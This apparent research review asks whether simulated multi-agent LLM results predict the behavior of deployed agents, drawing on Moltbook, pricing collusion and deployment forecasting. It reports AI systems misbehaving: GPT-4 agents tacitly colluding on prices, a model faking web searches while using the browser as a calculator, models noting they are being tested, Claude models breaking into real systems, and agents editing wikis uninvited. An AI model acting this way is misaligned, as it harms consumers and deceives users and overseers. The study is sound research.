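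In *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, Manik and Wang (2026) looked for norms in how agents respond to posts that could lead others to do something unsafe. They searched 39,026 posts for wording that suggests instructions, such as "run", "should" and "how to", and found it in 18.4 percent. They then sorted 5,712 comments by keyword, counting those with expressions such as "unsafe" or "don't do this" as enforcing a norm. Such comments were proportionally more common in replies to posts with instructions than in replies to other posts. Insults were rare in both cases.

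The study interprets this as the beginning of self-regulation, but keywords are a crude way to identify it. A post arguing that agents should have rights would count as an instruction, as would a post explaining how to secure a server. A reply agreeing with the post about servers might well contain the word "unsafe". The study also has no data on whether any agent followed an instruction or heeded a warning.

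Even genuine warnings would count as a norm, in the sense used for the laboratory experiments, only if agents could also reward or punish one another. Downvotes could serve as punishment, but they make up only 0.31 percent of votes in De Marzo and colleagues' data. The ten accounts that produced the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content in Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. The warnings could also come from safety training. A researcher could test this by showing the same posts to a fresh copy of a model outside Moltbook. If it warned about them just as often, the warnings would not depend on the community.

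### Who is behind the accounts

Early on, Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents. De Marzo and colleagues report that the security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 accounts each. Most of these accounts never posted, so the average does not apply directly to the 184,909 active agents. But shared ownership means agents on Moltbook are not independent of one another in the way a statistical test usually assumes. If one owner gives 88 agents the same model and instructions, and they all use the same slogan, one person's choice looks like a convention among 88 agents.

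Zerhoudi and colleagues reach a very different figure. They found 106,916 accounts on X linked to agents, nearly all of them to just one agent each, and conclude that each agent has its own human and that there are no bot farms. This doesn't follow, because one person can open many accounts on X. Of the linked accounts, 71 percent had neither a profile picture nor a description, and the median number of followers was zero.

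Owners also set each agent's personality, interests and tone in a file that researchers cannot see. Researchers usually don't know which model an agent runs on either, since only 1.5 percent of agents name one in their profile. When an agent keeps returning to the same subject, the reason could be the model, the owner's instructions or the other agents.

Nobody verified that the agents acted on their own. Anyone with an account's access key could post in its name, and for a time an unsecured database let outsiders post as any agent. Brach and colleagues cite an analysis in which activity peaked during North American and European business hours, which suggests that owners often prompted their agents to post. De Marzo and colleagues respond to such doubts by arguing that there was too much activity for people to have directed each interaction. This is reasonable, but an owner can influence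 thousands of comments with one instruction or script.

In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents with little autonomy form a society of their operators, not of the agents. Their example is automated trading, where programs interact constantly but only carry out strategies that firms have chosen. They consider autonomy one of four requirements for a society of agents, along with individual objectives, shared rules, and sustained large-scale interaction. In their view, no existing system meets all four.

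### Separating human influence from the agents' own behavior

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to measure agents' autonomy from the timing of their posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly regular intervals, while an owner who steps in will make the intervals less regular. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, and gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give about 1.3. Ning Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as under human influence.

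The data cover the first two weeks. Of the 9,838 accounts that had posted often enough to classify, 15.3 percent counted as autonomous, 54.8 percent counted as human-influenced, and the rest fell in between.

There are good reasons to doubt these percentages. An agent that posts at only one visit in five, at random, will have a coefficient of about 0.89, so it will not count as autonomous even if its owner never intervenes. The visiting interval also changed during the two weeks. An agent that posted at every visit, for five days at four-hour intervals and five days at half-hour intervals, would have a coefficient of about 1.24 and would count as human-influenced. By contrast, Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 most active agents in their data, often with bursts of several actions within a second, and took this as a sign of automation.

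Ning Li tests the method mainly against a shutdown that followed the security breach. When the site came back, owners had to renew their agents' access. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 percent were irregular, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and Ning Li takes this as a sign that people were operating them. But the paper also attributes a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart to agents that resumed before their owners returned. These explanations are hard to reconcile. If every account needed its owner's help to return, the order of return mostly reflects how attentive the owners were.

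The paper also traces six phenomena that had made headlines to the first account that posted about each. None came from a clearly regular account. Claims of consciousness, the religion (called Crustafarianism) and cryptocurrency promotion started with irregular accounts, and the manifestos against humanity started with one in the middle range. Timing was not enough to classify the other two originators. However, only 15.3 percent of accounts were classified as regular, so four accounts picked at random would have about an even chance of including no regular ones.

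Ning Li also cites the decline of these themes after the shutdown as evidence that they depended on people. Crustafarianism, for example, fell from 0.51 to 0.18 percent of posts. But the phrase "my human", which Ning Li traces to the site's own instructions, fell even more sharply, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent. A decline after the shutdown therefore doesn't show whether a theme came from owners or from the instructions, and some of these themes may just have gone out of fashion.

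The evidence of coordinated spam is much stronger. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about a third of those collected up to that point, nearly all on February 5. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A single script or operator probably controlled all four accounts, whatever they ran on. A researcher who treated all comments from that week as the behavior of independent agents would largely have been describing that one script or operator.

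Human influence on Moltbook was probably extensive, but nobody has measured how much of the activity it accounts for. The famous posts are poor evidence of what agents do by themselves, although the evidence that people wrote or prompted them is incomplete.

### Agents that nobody invited

The wiki that De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia studied avoids some of these problems. In May and June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit a few small public wikis, and used the wikis to help one another with a timed test. Nobody had told them to take part, and each agent lasted about an hour. The record also shows what each page contained before an edit, so the researchers could estimate how much agents copied what they could see.

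Across 1,201 usernames, agents copied words from recent names roughly in proportion to how common those words were. If two in ten recent names contained the word "Scout", about two in ten newcomers used it in theirs. Some pages called the fourth round of the test "R4" and others "#4", and newcomers also mostly copied whichever form was more common on the page. When the page and other recent edits favored different forms, agents followed the page 72 percent of the time.

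This field test supports part of the laboratory work on conventions. Agents picked up arbitrary names from one another without a reward for matching, but they did not all settle on the same ones. Most pages were fairly consistent internally and differed from other pages. The conformity experiments help explain this. In their equation, copying a form in exact proportion to how common it is corresponds to a majority pull β of about 1 near an even split, which is too weak to keep a group on one side. On the wiki, the response was slightly weaker than proportional for most forms.

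The wiki also has limits. The researchers know what was visible but not what each agent read, and one agent could use several names. The agents came from a single company's tests, so they were probably less varied than those on Moltbook.

### Which laboratory findings Moltbook can test

Moltbook can help determine which simulated network is realistic. In the large naming games, outcomes sometimes depended on whether agents kept meeting the same few neighbors or constantly changing partners. According to Ning Li, 85.9 percent of first contacts between two agents on Moltbook began when one commented on the other's new post, which had few upvotes, and agents rarely reciprocated. This is closer to a population with changing partners. The agents in the best-connected positions on Moltbook also changed from day to day, which matters for the finding that a small committed minority can overturn a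 convention from such positions.

The site's changes to its instructions are also a useful test of how sensitive agents are to wording. Laboratory groups behaved differently when researchers altered a sentence in the prompt, and the agents on Moltbook apparently did too when the site edited its instructions, despite their different owners and personalities.

Other findings cannot be tested by observing Moltbook. To detect a collective bias, a researcher must know what agents prefer before they interact, which is impossible when the models and instructions are unknown. Estimating a critical mass requires knowing which agents are committed, but an owner with dozens of accounts may have created a committed minority that nobody can identify. There is also only one Moltbook, so researchers cannot rerun it to see whether the same population would have developed different customs. Its posts and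 votes are not a shared stock that agents can exhaust, so the site provides little evidence about the findings of the fishery experiments.

Researchers could avoid some of these limits by adding their own agents, with known models and instructions, and assigning votes at random. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite an experiment on a human website that found a single upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely. Repeating it on Moltbook would show whether accounts there follow one another's votes. Researchers could also run it among only their own agents to see whether the models do so without help from owners.

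## Pricing algorithms: simulated results checked against markets

Pricing allows a more direct comparison between simulated and deployed programs than Moltbook does. Economists first simulated programs that competed with each other on price, and others later looked for similar behavior among German petrol stations. The simulated programs were not language models, but later experiments put language-model agents in the same simulated market.

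The concern is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without any agreement because each expects the others to retaliate against a price cut. Customers pay more, but competition law mostly targets explicit agreements.

### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two firms selling similar products that each cost 1 per unit to supply. The firms set their prices simultaneously each period. If both charge the competitive price, about 1.47, neither can earn more in that period by changing its own price. Their joint profit is highest if both charge the monopoly price, about 1.92. The profits below follow from the researchers' demand formula, scaled to a market of at most 100 units per period.

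| Firm A's price | Firm B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 | 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| 1.92 | 1.92 | 34 | 34 |
| 1.66 | 1.92 | 41 | 20 |
| 1.54 | 1.54 | 25 | 25 |

If both firms charge 1.92, A can gain 7 by cutting its price to 1.66 for one period. But if B retaliates and both charge 1.54 in the next period, A loses 9. A single period of retaliation therefore makes the cut unprofitable, provided A values profit in the next period almost as much as profit in this one.

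The programs had to discover this by trial and error, using a method called Q-learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), which give the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. The situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. With 15 possible prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 estimates. After each period, the program updates the one it has just tested:

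new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, a′)]

Here π is the profit just earned, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest estimate in the new situation s′. The weight on future profit, δ, was 0.95. The learning rate α, which was 0.15 in the main experiment, sets how far the estimate moves at each update. Because the estimate includes later profit as well as immediate profit, a price cut that provokes retaliation ends up with a low estimate. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually shifted to choosing the price with the highest estimate.

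Calvano and colleagues ran the main experiment 1,000 times. On average, the programs ended up with 85 percent of the extra profit that a monopoly would earn over competing firms. To find out why neither program undercut the other, they forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other then cut its own price. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. In most cases, both programs returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The forced cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases.

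The price wars and a test with short-sighted programs are better evidence of collusion than high prices alone, because programs that learn badly can also overcharge. When the researchers lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35 in that test, the programs earned only 16 percent of the extra profit, and much of that 16 percent could come from the limited choice of prices.

The outcome varied between runs although the settings were identical. Just over a quarter of runs ended with both programs charging the same constant price, nearly always between 1.62 and 1.97. The others ended with unequal prices, repeating cycles or both. (*In Search of Machine Normativity* treats this variety as a mark of a norm.)

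### Margins at German petrol stations

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a public database within a minute, but not what software they use. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu therefore had to infer which stations had adopted pricing algorithms, which became widely available in Germany in 2017. According to a summary of the study by Clark and Ershov (2023), the researchers looked for sudden changes in four aspects of a station's pricing: how often it changed its price, how fast it responded to competitors, and how it reacted to oil prices and to local weather. A station counted as an adopter if the sharpest changes in at least two of these fell within the same four weeks. About 20 percent of stations qualified, most of them in the summer of 2017.

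Adopters might have earned more anyway, for instance because capable managers are more likely to buy new software. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted as a sign of support from its head office, which should not depend on any one station's manager. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins, the gap between the retail and wholesale price, by roughly 15 percent.

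The comparison between local markets is more revealing, because software that helped mainly by forecasting demand should have benefited a station whatever its neighbor did. In a 2021 draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues report no change in average margins where only one of two local stations had adopted the software. Where both had, margins were 3.2 cents per liter, or about 38 percent, higher than where neither had. Stations without a local competitor saw no significant change. In the published version, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), they confirm that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all the stations adopted the software.

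The result for fully automated markets also seems fairly robust. The draft used three habits instead of four to classify stations as adopters, counted about 30 percent of stations as adopters, and put the average effect of adoption at 9 percent instead of 15. But the increase in markets where all stations adopted hardly changed between versions, and was almost 40 percent in the final one.

In markets where every station had adopted pricing algorithms, stations became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. The method counted a faster response to competitors as one sign of adoption, which explains part of this result, but not why the change was limited to price cuts.

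Even so, this is only indirect evidence of the mechanism in the simulation. Nobody outside the firms knows how the software worked, or whether neighboring stations used the same product. The one supplier whose method the draft describes in detail seems to have used a simpler kind of learning than Q-learning, and told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. Another supplier advertised that its software avoided price wars. If developers built in that caution, the software didn't have to learn it from competitors. Immediate price matching is also milder than the simulated punishment, in which the rival often set a price below the one it was responding to.

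### Language-model agents in the same market

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) replaced the Q-learning programs with two GPT-4 agents. In each of 300 periods, each agent saw up to 100 periods of prices and its own sales and profits, read its notes from the previous period, and set a price. The prompt set the goal of maximizing long-run profit but did not mention collusion, include the demand formula or disclose that the competitor was also a program.

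The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, running each 21 times. The first repeated the importance of profit and warned against actions that "undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Prices were above the competitive level with both versions, averaging 1.69 with the second and more with the first. Profits with the first version were close to those of a monopoly.

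When the researchers asked agents with the first prompt whether a lower price would usually sell more, the agents said yes in all 20 trials, so the second prompt told them nothing new about undercutting. The difference in wording seems to have changed what the agents paid attention to. Agents with the first prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars than agents with the second.

To test whether such notes affect prices, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopoly markup. Sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. Both replacements also erased the agent's other notes, but losing those notes cannot explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

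The evidence of punishment is weaker for these agents than for the Q-learning programs. When a competitor's price was 10 cents lower, agents with the first prompt charged about 1 cent less in the next period, and agents with the second about 0.2 cents less. These figures come from ordinary play, so a deliberate price cut might provoke a stronger reaction. Forcing one agent to cut its price, as Calvano and colleagues did, would show how strongly the other retaliates.

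In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using only the first prompt. The average profit was about halfway between the competitive and monopoly levels, slightly lower than GPT-4's with the second prompt. GPT-5.2 still overcharged, but by less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt.

How a firm connects the model to its market can matter as much as the instructions it gives the model. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which customers buy only from the cheapest seller. Agents that read the full price history and set a price every period kept prices high. Other agents received a summary and chose, every 25 periods, the probability of charging each price. When these agents faced each other, their prices moved toward the competitive level. In *Market Signal Injection*, Lee and Park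 (2026) changed agents' prices by adding commentary on the market's mood without changing the numbers.

Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI for pricing, but adoption alone does not show how the tools affect prices. They also cite research by Adams and colleagues in which markups grew faster at firms that had adopted AI pricing. That research covers AI pricing in general, so it cannot show how language-model agents affect a market.

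### Objections to the simulations

One objection is that the simulated programs learned too slowly to matter. At a typical setting, Calvano's programs needed 850,000 periods to settle, or about eight years if prices change every five minutes. The researchers reply that profits began to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs before using them. But training against one rival transfers poorly to another. When the researchers paired trained programs with new rivals, the extra profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent of the monopoly gain. With further learning, it recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, though not quite to its earlier level.

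In the German draft, margins started to rise about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted. Assad and colleagues take the delay as a sign of learning, but it is too short to match the simulation, whose 850,000 periods would fit into a year only if stations set a new price every 37 seconds. If the software learned to keep prices high, it must have done so in fewer periods than the simulated programs, perhaps because it started from historical data. Language models avoid this problem because they are already trained, and GPT-4 agents reached high prices within 300 periods.

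Another objection is that the simulated market is too simple, with two firms, fixed costs and steady demand. Calvano and colleagues tested several complications, but only one at a time. The programs still gained 64 percent of the extra monopoly profit with three firms and 56 percent with four. The figure stayed at 70 percent or more when demand varied at random, and fell below 60 percent when a competitor kept entering and leaving. The researchers did not test lasting changes in one firm's costs, which could make it hard for a rival to tell a price cut that reflects lower costs from an attempt to undercut it. The German stations faced real changes in costs and demand, so the petrol study partly answers this objection. But the public database let every station see its competitors' prices almost immediately, which makes retaliation easier than in many other markets.

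A third concern is that coordination may be easier between identical programs. Fish and colleagues gave two GPT-4 agents different prompts, and both still charged more than the competitive price. The agent whose prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more than its rival. Bichler and colleagues went further by pairing agents that received different information and answered in different forms. In some of these markets, one agent set a high price and the other stayed just below it, which kept both prices above cost.

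The choice of learning method is a more serious problem for the original result. Bichler and colleagues also tested seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in all 28 pairings. In 25 of them, prices ended at or near the competitive level. Calvano's Q-learning programs had kept more than 77 percent of the extra monopoly profit even when their products were identical. Learning from experience is therefore not enough to produce high prices, and a prediction for a real market depends on which method its sellers use.

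### What the market data could confirm

The petrol data matched the simulation on the main point. Margins rose where stations using pricing software competed with each other, but not where only one station had adopted it. This supports the general prediction that pricing software can weaken competition once all the local sellers use it. The study did not test a forecast made in advance, because the stations adopted their software about three years before Calvano and colleagues published their paper, but the data could still have contradicted the simulation.

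The simulation was less useful for predicting the size of the increase. At a price of 1.78, the simulated markup is about two thirds higher than at the competitive price, while the stations' margins rose by almost 40 percent. There is no particular reason to expect these figures to agree, because the researchers did not design the simulated demand to match demand for petrol, and nobody knows how close the stations were to competitive prices before they adopted pricing algorithms.

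The market data also could not show what the software would have done in situations that never arose. Calvano and colleagues could force a price cut and watch the response, but the economists studying German stations had to rely on whatever cuts the stations made, and they could not rerun a local market to see whether it would settle at a different price. Germany has many two-station markets, but they differ in traffic, customers and costs, so differences in their margins don't show that chance events led them to different outcomes.

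Investigators with access to the software could close part of this gap. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities obtain suspect algorithms and test them in a simulation of their industry, where investigators could force the same price cut. To test a language-model agent, they would need its prompt, its memory and the format of its market data as well as the model, since each can change the prices the agent sets.

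## What must carry over from a simulation to deployed agents

A simulated result can support three kinds of prediction about deployed agents: that an effect can occur, its direction, and its size. The pricing simulation predicted the direction of the change at German petrol stations better than it predicted the size.

### Possibility, direction and size

One sound experiment is enough to show that an effect can occur. The naming games, for example, showed that a group can be biased even when its members are not. Whether deployed agents develop such a bias depends on whether they also copy their recent partners. Predicting the direction of the bias requires knowing more, such as which model the agents use and sometimes who meets whom. The size of an effect is the hardest thing to carry over, because nearly every detail of an experiment can change it.

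The closest comparison between a simulation and logs of real use covers all three kinds of prediction, but it involves one model talking with its users rather than agents that affect each other. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations between users and an existing OpenAI model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the next model write the reply. Another model checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tools. After the new model's release, they checked its real conversations the same way. They analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and for GPT-5.4 they fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates.

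The method did well at showing which misbehaviors could occur. GPT-5.1 had introduced a new one, using the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and a simulated deployment would have revealed this before release. The method also did well at predicting whether rates would rise or fall. Among 13 comparisons in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, was right in seven.

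The forecasts of size were much rougher. Most were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, but GPT-5.4 used the calculator trick 21 times as often as predicted (35.2 times per 100,000 replies instead of 1.7). Across all 20 kinds of misbehavior, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real software around the model, and much less from changes in what users asked. Even so, OpenAI has started using the method alongside its other checks, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

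Errors of this kind could matter more among interacting agents, because agents respond to each other's answers. In the worked example on conformity, a difference of eight percentage points in how one agent chose determined whether a large group could stay stuck on an opinion it disfavored. A forecast with an error of that size for one agent could therefore be wrong about whether the group could stay stuck.

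### Several models in one population

Most of the simulated groups ran on a single model, while deployed agents run on many. Mixed groups in the shared fishery sometimes failed even when the stronger model had a perfect record on its own. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in ALEM, a survival game in which agents have no shared stock to protect.

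In ALEM, a team of three agents explores, gathers materials, builds and fights, and each agent specializes as a warrior, forager or miner. Some tasks require several agents to act at the same time. In others, one agent starts something and another has to finish it within a short time. The researchers scored these coordination tasks separately from ordinary ones, as percentages of the highest possible reward.

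Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor predictor of skill at coordination. In the hardest setting, teams running on GPT-5.4 had the second-best score among language models on ordinary tasks, 11.8 percent, but scored 4.2 percent on coordination. Teams running on the much smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 5.9 percent on ordinary tasks and 9.5 percent on coordination.

The researchers then formed six mixed teams, each combining three models, and compared each team's results with the average its three models achieved in single-model teams. All six mixed teams did worse on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, while five did better on ordinary tasks. Forecasts based on those averages would therefore have overestimated coordination for all six teams.

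Role assignment also mattered. A team of one Gemini 3.1 Pro agent and two Gemma agents scored 5.0 percent on coordination with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 percent after all three switched roles. The same models averaged 11.9 percent in single-model teams. Tessera and colleagues call these results initial evidence, which is fair because the six teams include only five combinations of models and most played only ten games.

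Studying mixed populations in the naming game would take little compute. A program could give some agents GPT-4o's recorded table of responses and others Phi-4's. This would be especially informative for "her" and "his", since GPT-4o groups and Phi-4 groups settled on opposite words.

A forecast for a real population would still require knowing its mix of models. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) analyzes an archive of 90,704 active Moltbook agents, but the archive doesn't record which model any of them used. Knowing a model's name would not be enough either, because a deployed model's behavior changes over time. In the data from Williams and colleagues, the typical rate of misbehavior varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next. The researchers note that OpenAI was also changing its own instructions to the models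 during this time, which could explain some of the variation.

### Roles, memory and tools

Owners often tell an agent whom it represents. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (Manoranjan and Gaikwad, 2026) tested how much such a role can change a group's behavior. Four agents played an industrialist, a government, an environmental activist and a citizen. Each chose once between two actions, such as clean or polluting production, without seeing the others' choices.

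The experiment covered 53 scenarios. In 41 of them, everyone choosing the green action was a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own choice. In the other 12, everyone choosing the harmful action was an equilibrium. The researchers varied whether the prompt described each role's motives and whether it included a table of payoffs for all 16 combinations of choices.

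In the 12 scenarios that rewarded pollution, groups running on Qwen2.5-32B reached an equilibrium in 90 percent of runs when they saw the payoffs and had no description of their motives. When they had a description, they almost never reached one, even if they also saw the payoffs. Groups running on small Llama and Mistral models never reached an equilibrium in these scenarios under any condition.

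Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that a described identity overrides incentives and that agents without one may follow the payoffs. The rest of their data casts doubt on the second claim. In the green scenarios, adding the payoff table to prompts without described motives reduced the share of Qwen2.5-32B runs that reached an equilibrium from 96.1 to 16.6 percent, even though the payoffs supported the green outcome. These prompts also included an instruction to act strategically, which, combined with a table of numbers, may have cued the model to act selfishly.

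The researchers also tried seven versions of the role descriptions. With the incentives unchanged, these produced an average of between 2.2 and 2.4 different outcomes per scenario, though some of that variety could be due to chance. All four models were small and the agents played only one round, so the numbers may not apply to current products. But the study gives good reason to test agents with the instructions owners actually write, since a forecast based on agents without roles could be wrong even about the direction.

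Deployed agents also differ from simulated ones in how much they remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues observe that designers of simulations usually give agents goals, memory and a social setting, all of which encourage social behavior, while Moltbook's agents had little of these. Other deployed agents may remember far more than the five meetings that agents in the naming game remembered.

The effect of a longer memory is hard to predict because models use it differently. When Tessera and colleagues took away agents' private notes, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5 to 13.1 percent, while Gemma 4 31B's barely changed. Gemini had used its notes to plan several moves ahead, whereas Gemma had mostly listed its position and condition, which it could see anyway.

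Tools are harder to simulate than memory. A coding agent may make hundreds of requests to outside programs, and the responses depend on files and services that keep changing. Researchers can't let an unreleased model act on live systems to test it. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model generate the tools' responses, with access to the original log, a copy of the code, records of earlier requests, and network services that it could read but not change. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the second model had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the time, close to chance, when the second model had all of them.

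The researchers had tuned the simulation against that judge, so this result is less impressive than it looks. But they also found that GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often in simulated sessions as in real ones, which matters more for a forecast.

### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from ordinary evaluations as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations and 5.12 percent of the simulated conversations that the researchers had built from real ones.

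A model that can recognize a test when asked may not think about being tested while it acts. GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that its alignment was being tested in 1.2 percent of cases in one group of alignment tests and 26.8 percent in another, compared with 0.018 percent in real conversations. It never did so in tests of ability such as mathematics and programming, although it could identify nearly all of them as tests. These figures only suggest what the model was thinking, because it may notice a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning.

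A prompt with numbered players and a points table probably looks as much like a test as an ordinary evaluation does. It is hard to predict how suspecting a test would change a group's behavior. In a fishing game, agents might share the lake more carefully to make a good impression, or they might empty it because the fish aren't real. Researchers could find out by comparing how agents behave in the fishing game and in a routine work task with the same arithmetic.

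In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems after their prompts had described the setting as a simulation. It concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. Each incident involved one agent working alone, so the assessment provides little evidence about how groups behave.

### Forecasting a critical mass on Moltbook

In the naming game, the committed minority needed to overturn an established letter ranged from 2 to 67 percent of the group. Somebody might want to use that range to forecast how many accounts it would take to replace a term that agents on Moltbook use for a recurring topic. The table lists what they would need to know.

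| What the forecaster needs | Why it matters | The situation on Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| The models and their shares | Critical mass differed widely between models | Few agents name their model |
| The models' preference between the two terms | Some established letters were much easier to overturn than others | Unknown without the models and owners' instructions |
| What agents see and remember | Shorter memories may make a group easier to tip | Posts are public, but nobody knows what each agent read |
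| Who meets whom | Committed agents in well-connected positions needed far smaller numbers | Replies are public, but the most prominent agents change daily |
| Which accounts are already committed | They count toward the critical mass | One owner may control dozens of accounts |
| What counts as a switch, and by when | Most naming games required 95 percent agreement within 30 rounds | The forecaster has to decide |

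Even with all this information, the answer might not be a single percentage. Agents on Moltbook earn no points for matching. The agents that left notes on public wikis didn't either, and they copied terms roughly in proportion to how often they saw them. Suppose that ordinary agents on Moltbook copy in exact proportion. Let c be the share of the population that always uses the new term, and x the share of ordinary agents that currently use it. In a large, fully mixed population, an ordinary agent then sees the new term in a share c + (1 − c)x of cases and adopts it with that probability, so

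dx/dt = c + (1 − c)x − x = c(1 − x)

where each agent makes one choice per unit of time. The right-hand side is positive until every agent has switched, so any committed minority wins in the end, however small. Starting from zero, the new term reaches 95 percent of ordinary agents after about 3/c choices per agent. This takes 150 choices if 2 percent of the population is committed and 30 if 10 percent is. A researcher who stopped the experiment after 30 rounds would report a critical mass of about 10 percent in a population that has no tipping point.

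A small change in the copying rule changes the answer again. If agents respond slightly less than proportionally, as they did for most forms on the wiki, the two terms coexist, and a small committed minority only shifts the balance between them. If agents favor the majority more strongly, there can be a tipping point. The forecaster would therefore have to measure how Moltbook agents with their owners' actual instructions respond to different mixtures of the two terms, then test the forecast in a few submolts before applying it to the whole site.

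Current evidence makes it reasonable to predict that committed accounts could change a term on Moltbook, but it gives no good basis for predicting which terms would be easiest to change or how many accounts it would take.

### Replaying the logs of deployed agents

Anagnou and Salge's *In Search of Machine Normativity* proposes using a deployed system's logs to restore it to an earlier moment, so that researchers don't have to guess at the agents' instructions and memories. Researchers would then remove one of the channels through which agents can reward or punish each other, let the agents continue from that moment, and check whether the pattern of behavior persists. The paper does not try this method.

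Suppose buyers' agents on a marketplace always pay early, and suppliers' agents publicly rate them. A researcher could restart the market with the ratings hidden. If buyers' agents began to pay late, the ratings had probably kept them paying early.

The researcher would also have to restart the market with the ratings visible, because the restart itself might change what agents do. Williams and colleagues ran a similar check by having GPT-5.4 answer its own past conversations again. This let them trace their largest errors to the simulated software.

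A replay soon departs from its log. If an agent pays late in the replay but paid on time in the original run, the log has no record of how the supplier would have reacted. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which replays recorded sessions between people and coding agents with a new agent in place of the old one, has this problem. Its simulated users ask only for what the real users asked for, although a different agent might have led them to make new requests. In a market of agents, researchers could partly avoid this by running all the agents again, if the old model versions are still available, but the rerun would still lack the owners who gave the agents instructions along the way.

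Restoring the starting point is also difficult. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines replays of failed runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated apps. It distinguishes between reproducing the text an agent saw, the changes to a database, and the hidden state on which later steps depend. Two ways of reconstructing the runs performed very differently under a strict comparison of text, but most of the difference disappeared when the comparison used the final state of the database. A replay can therefore reach the correct final state even if its text differs from the original. Matching text also doesn't guarantee that a replay has restored the hidden state that later steps need. In the marketplace, that hidden state would include each agent's private record of who had paid on time.

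A replay that starts after a custom has formed also can't show whether the same agents might have developed a different one. To test that, the researcher would have to run the system many times from a point before the custom formed.

Few people would have the necessary logs. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) warns that agents will increasingly interact with agents from other organizations, including unknown ones, and that some failures may be beyond the control of any single organization. Each organization would also have logs of only its own side of these interactions. Public data can help a little when the subject is a single model. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent private conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the average error in their forecasts rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. But the public conversations are between people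 and a chatbot, so they would not show how agents treat one another.

### Simulated evidence in reports on AI risk

Reports on AI risk use simulations mainly to show that a danger is possible. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes miscoordination, in which agents with the same goal fail to work together, from conflict between agents with different goals and from unwanted collusion. It illustrates the risks with real events, earlier research and new experiments. It cites the pricing simulation by Calvano and colleagues, among other work, on how groups of agents can combine or collude. The paper treats the likelihood and severity of these risks as questions that still need better tests.

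International assessments of AI risk now list failure to manage a shared resource among the documented reliability problems of AI systems, alongside invented legal precedents and airline fare policies. Chatbots have given false precedents and fares to real lawyers and passengers, but the evidence on shared resources comes largely from experiments such as GovSim. Evidence of similar failures among deployed agents remains limited. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the evidence behind current practices for managing agents varies in maturity and that work on multi-agent systems is still at the research stage.

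Hammond and colleagues recommend more open-ended simulations, and also studies of how well simulations match real deployments. Such a study of interacting agents could follow the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Researchers would record before release what they expect a population to do, in which direction and by how much, and then compare all three predictions with the logs.
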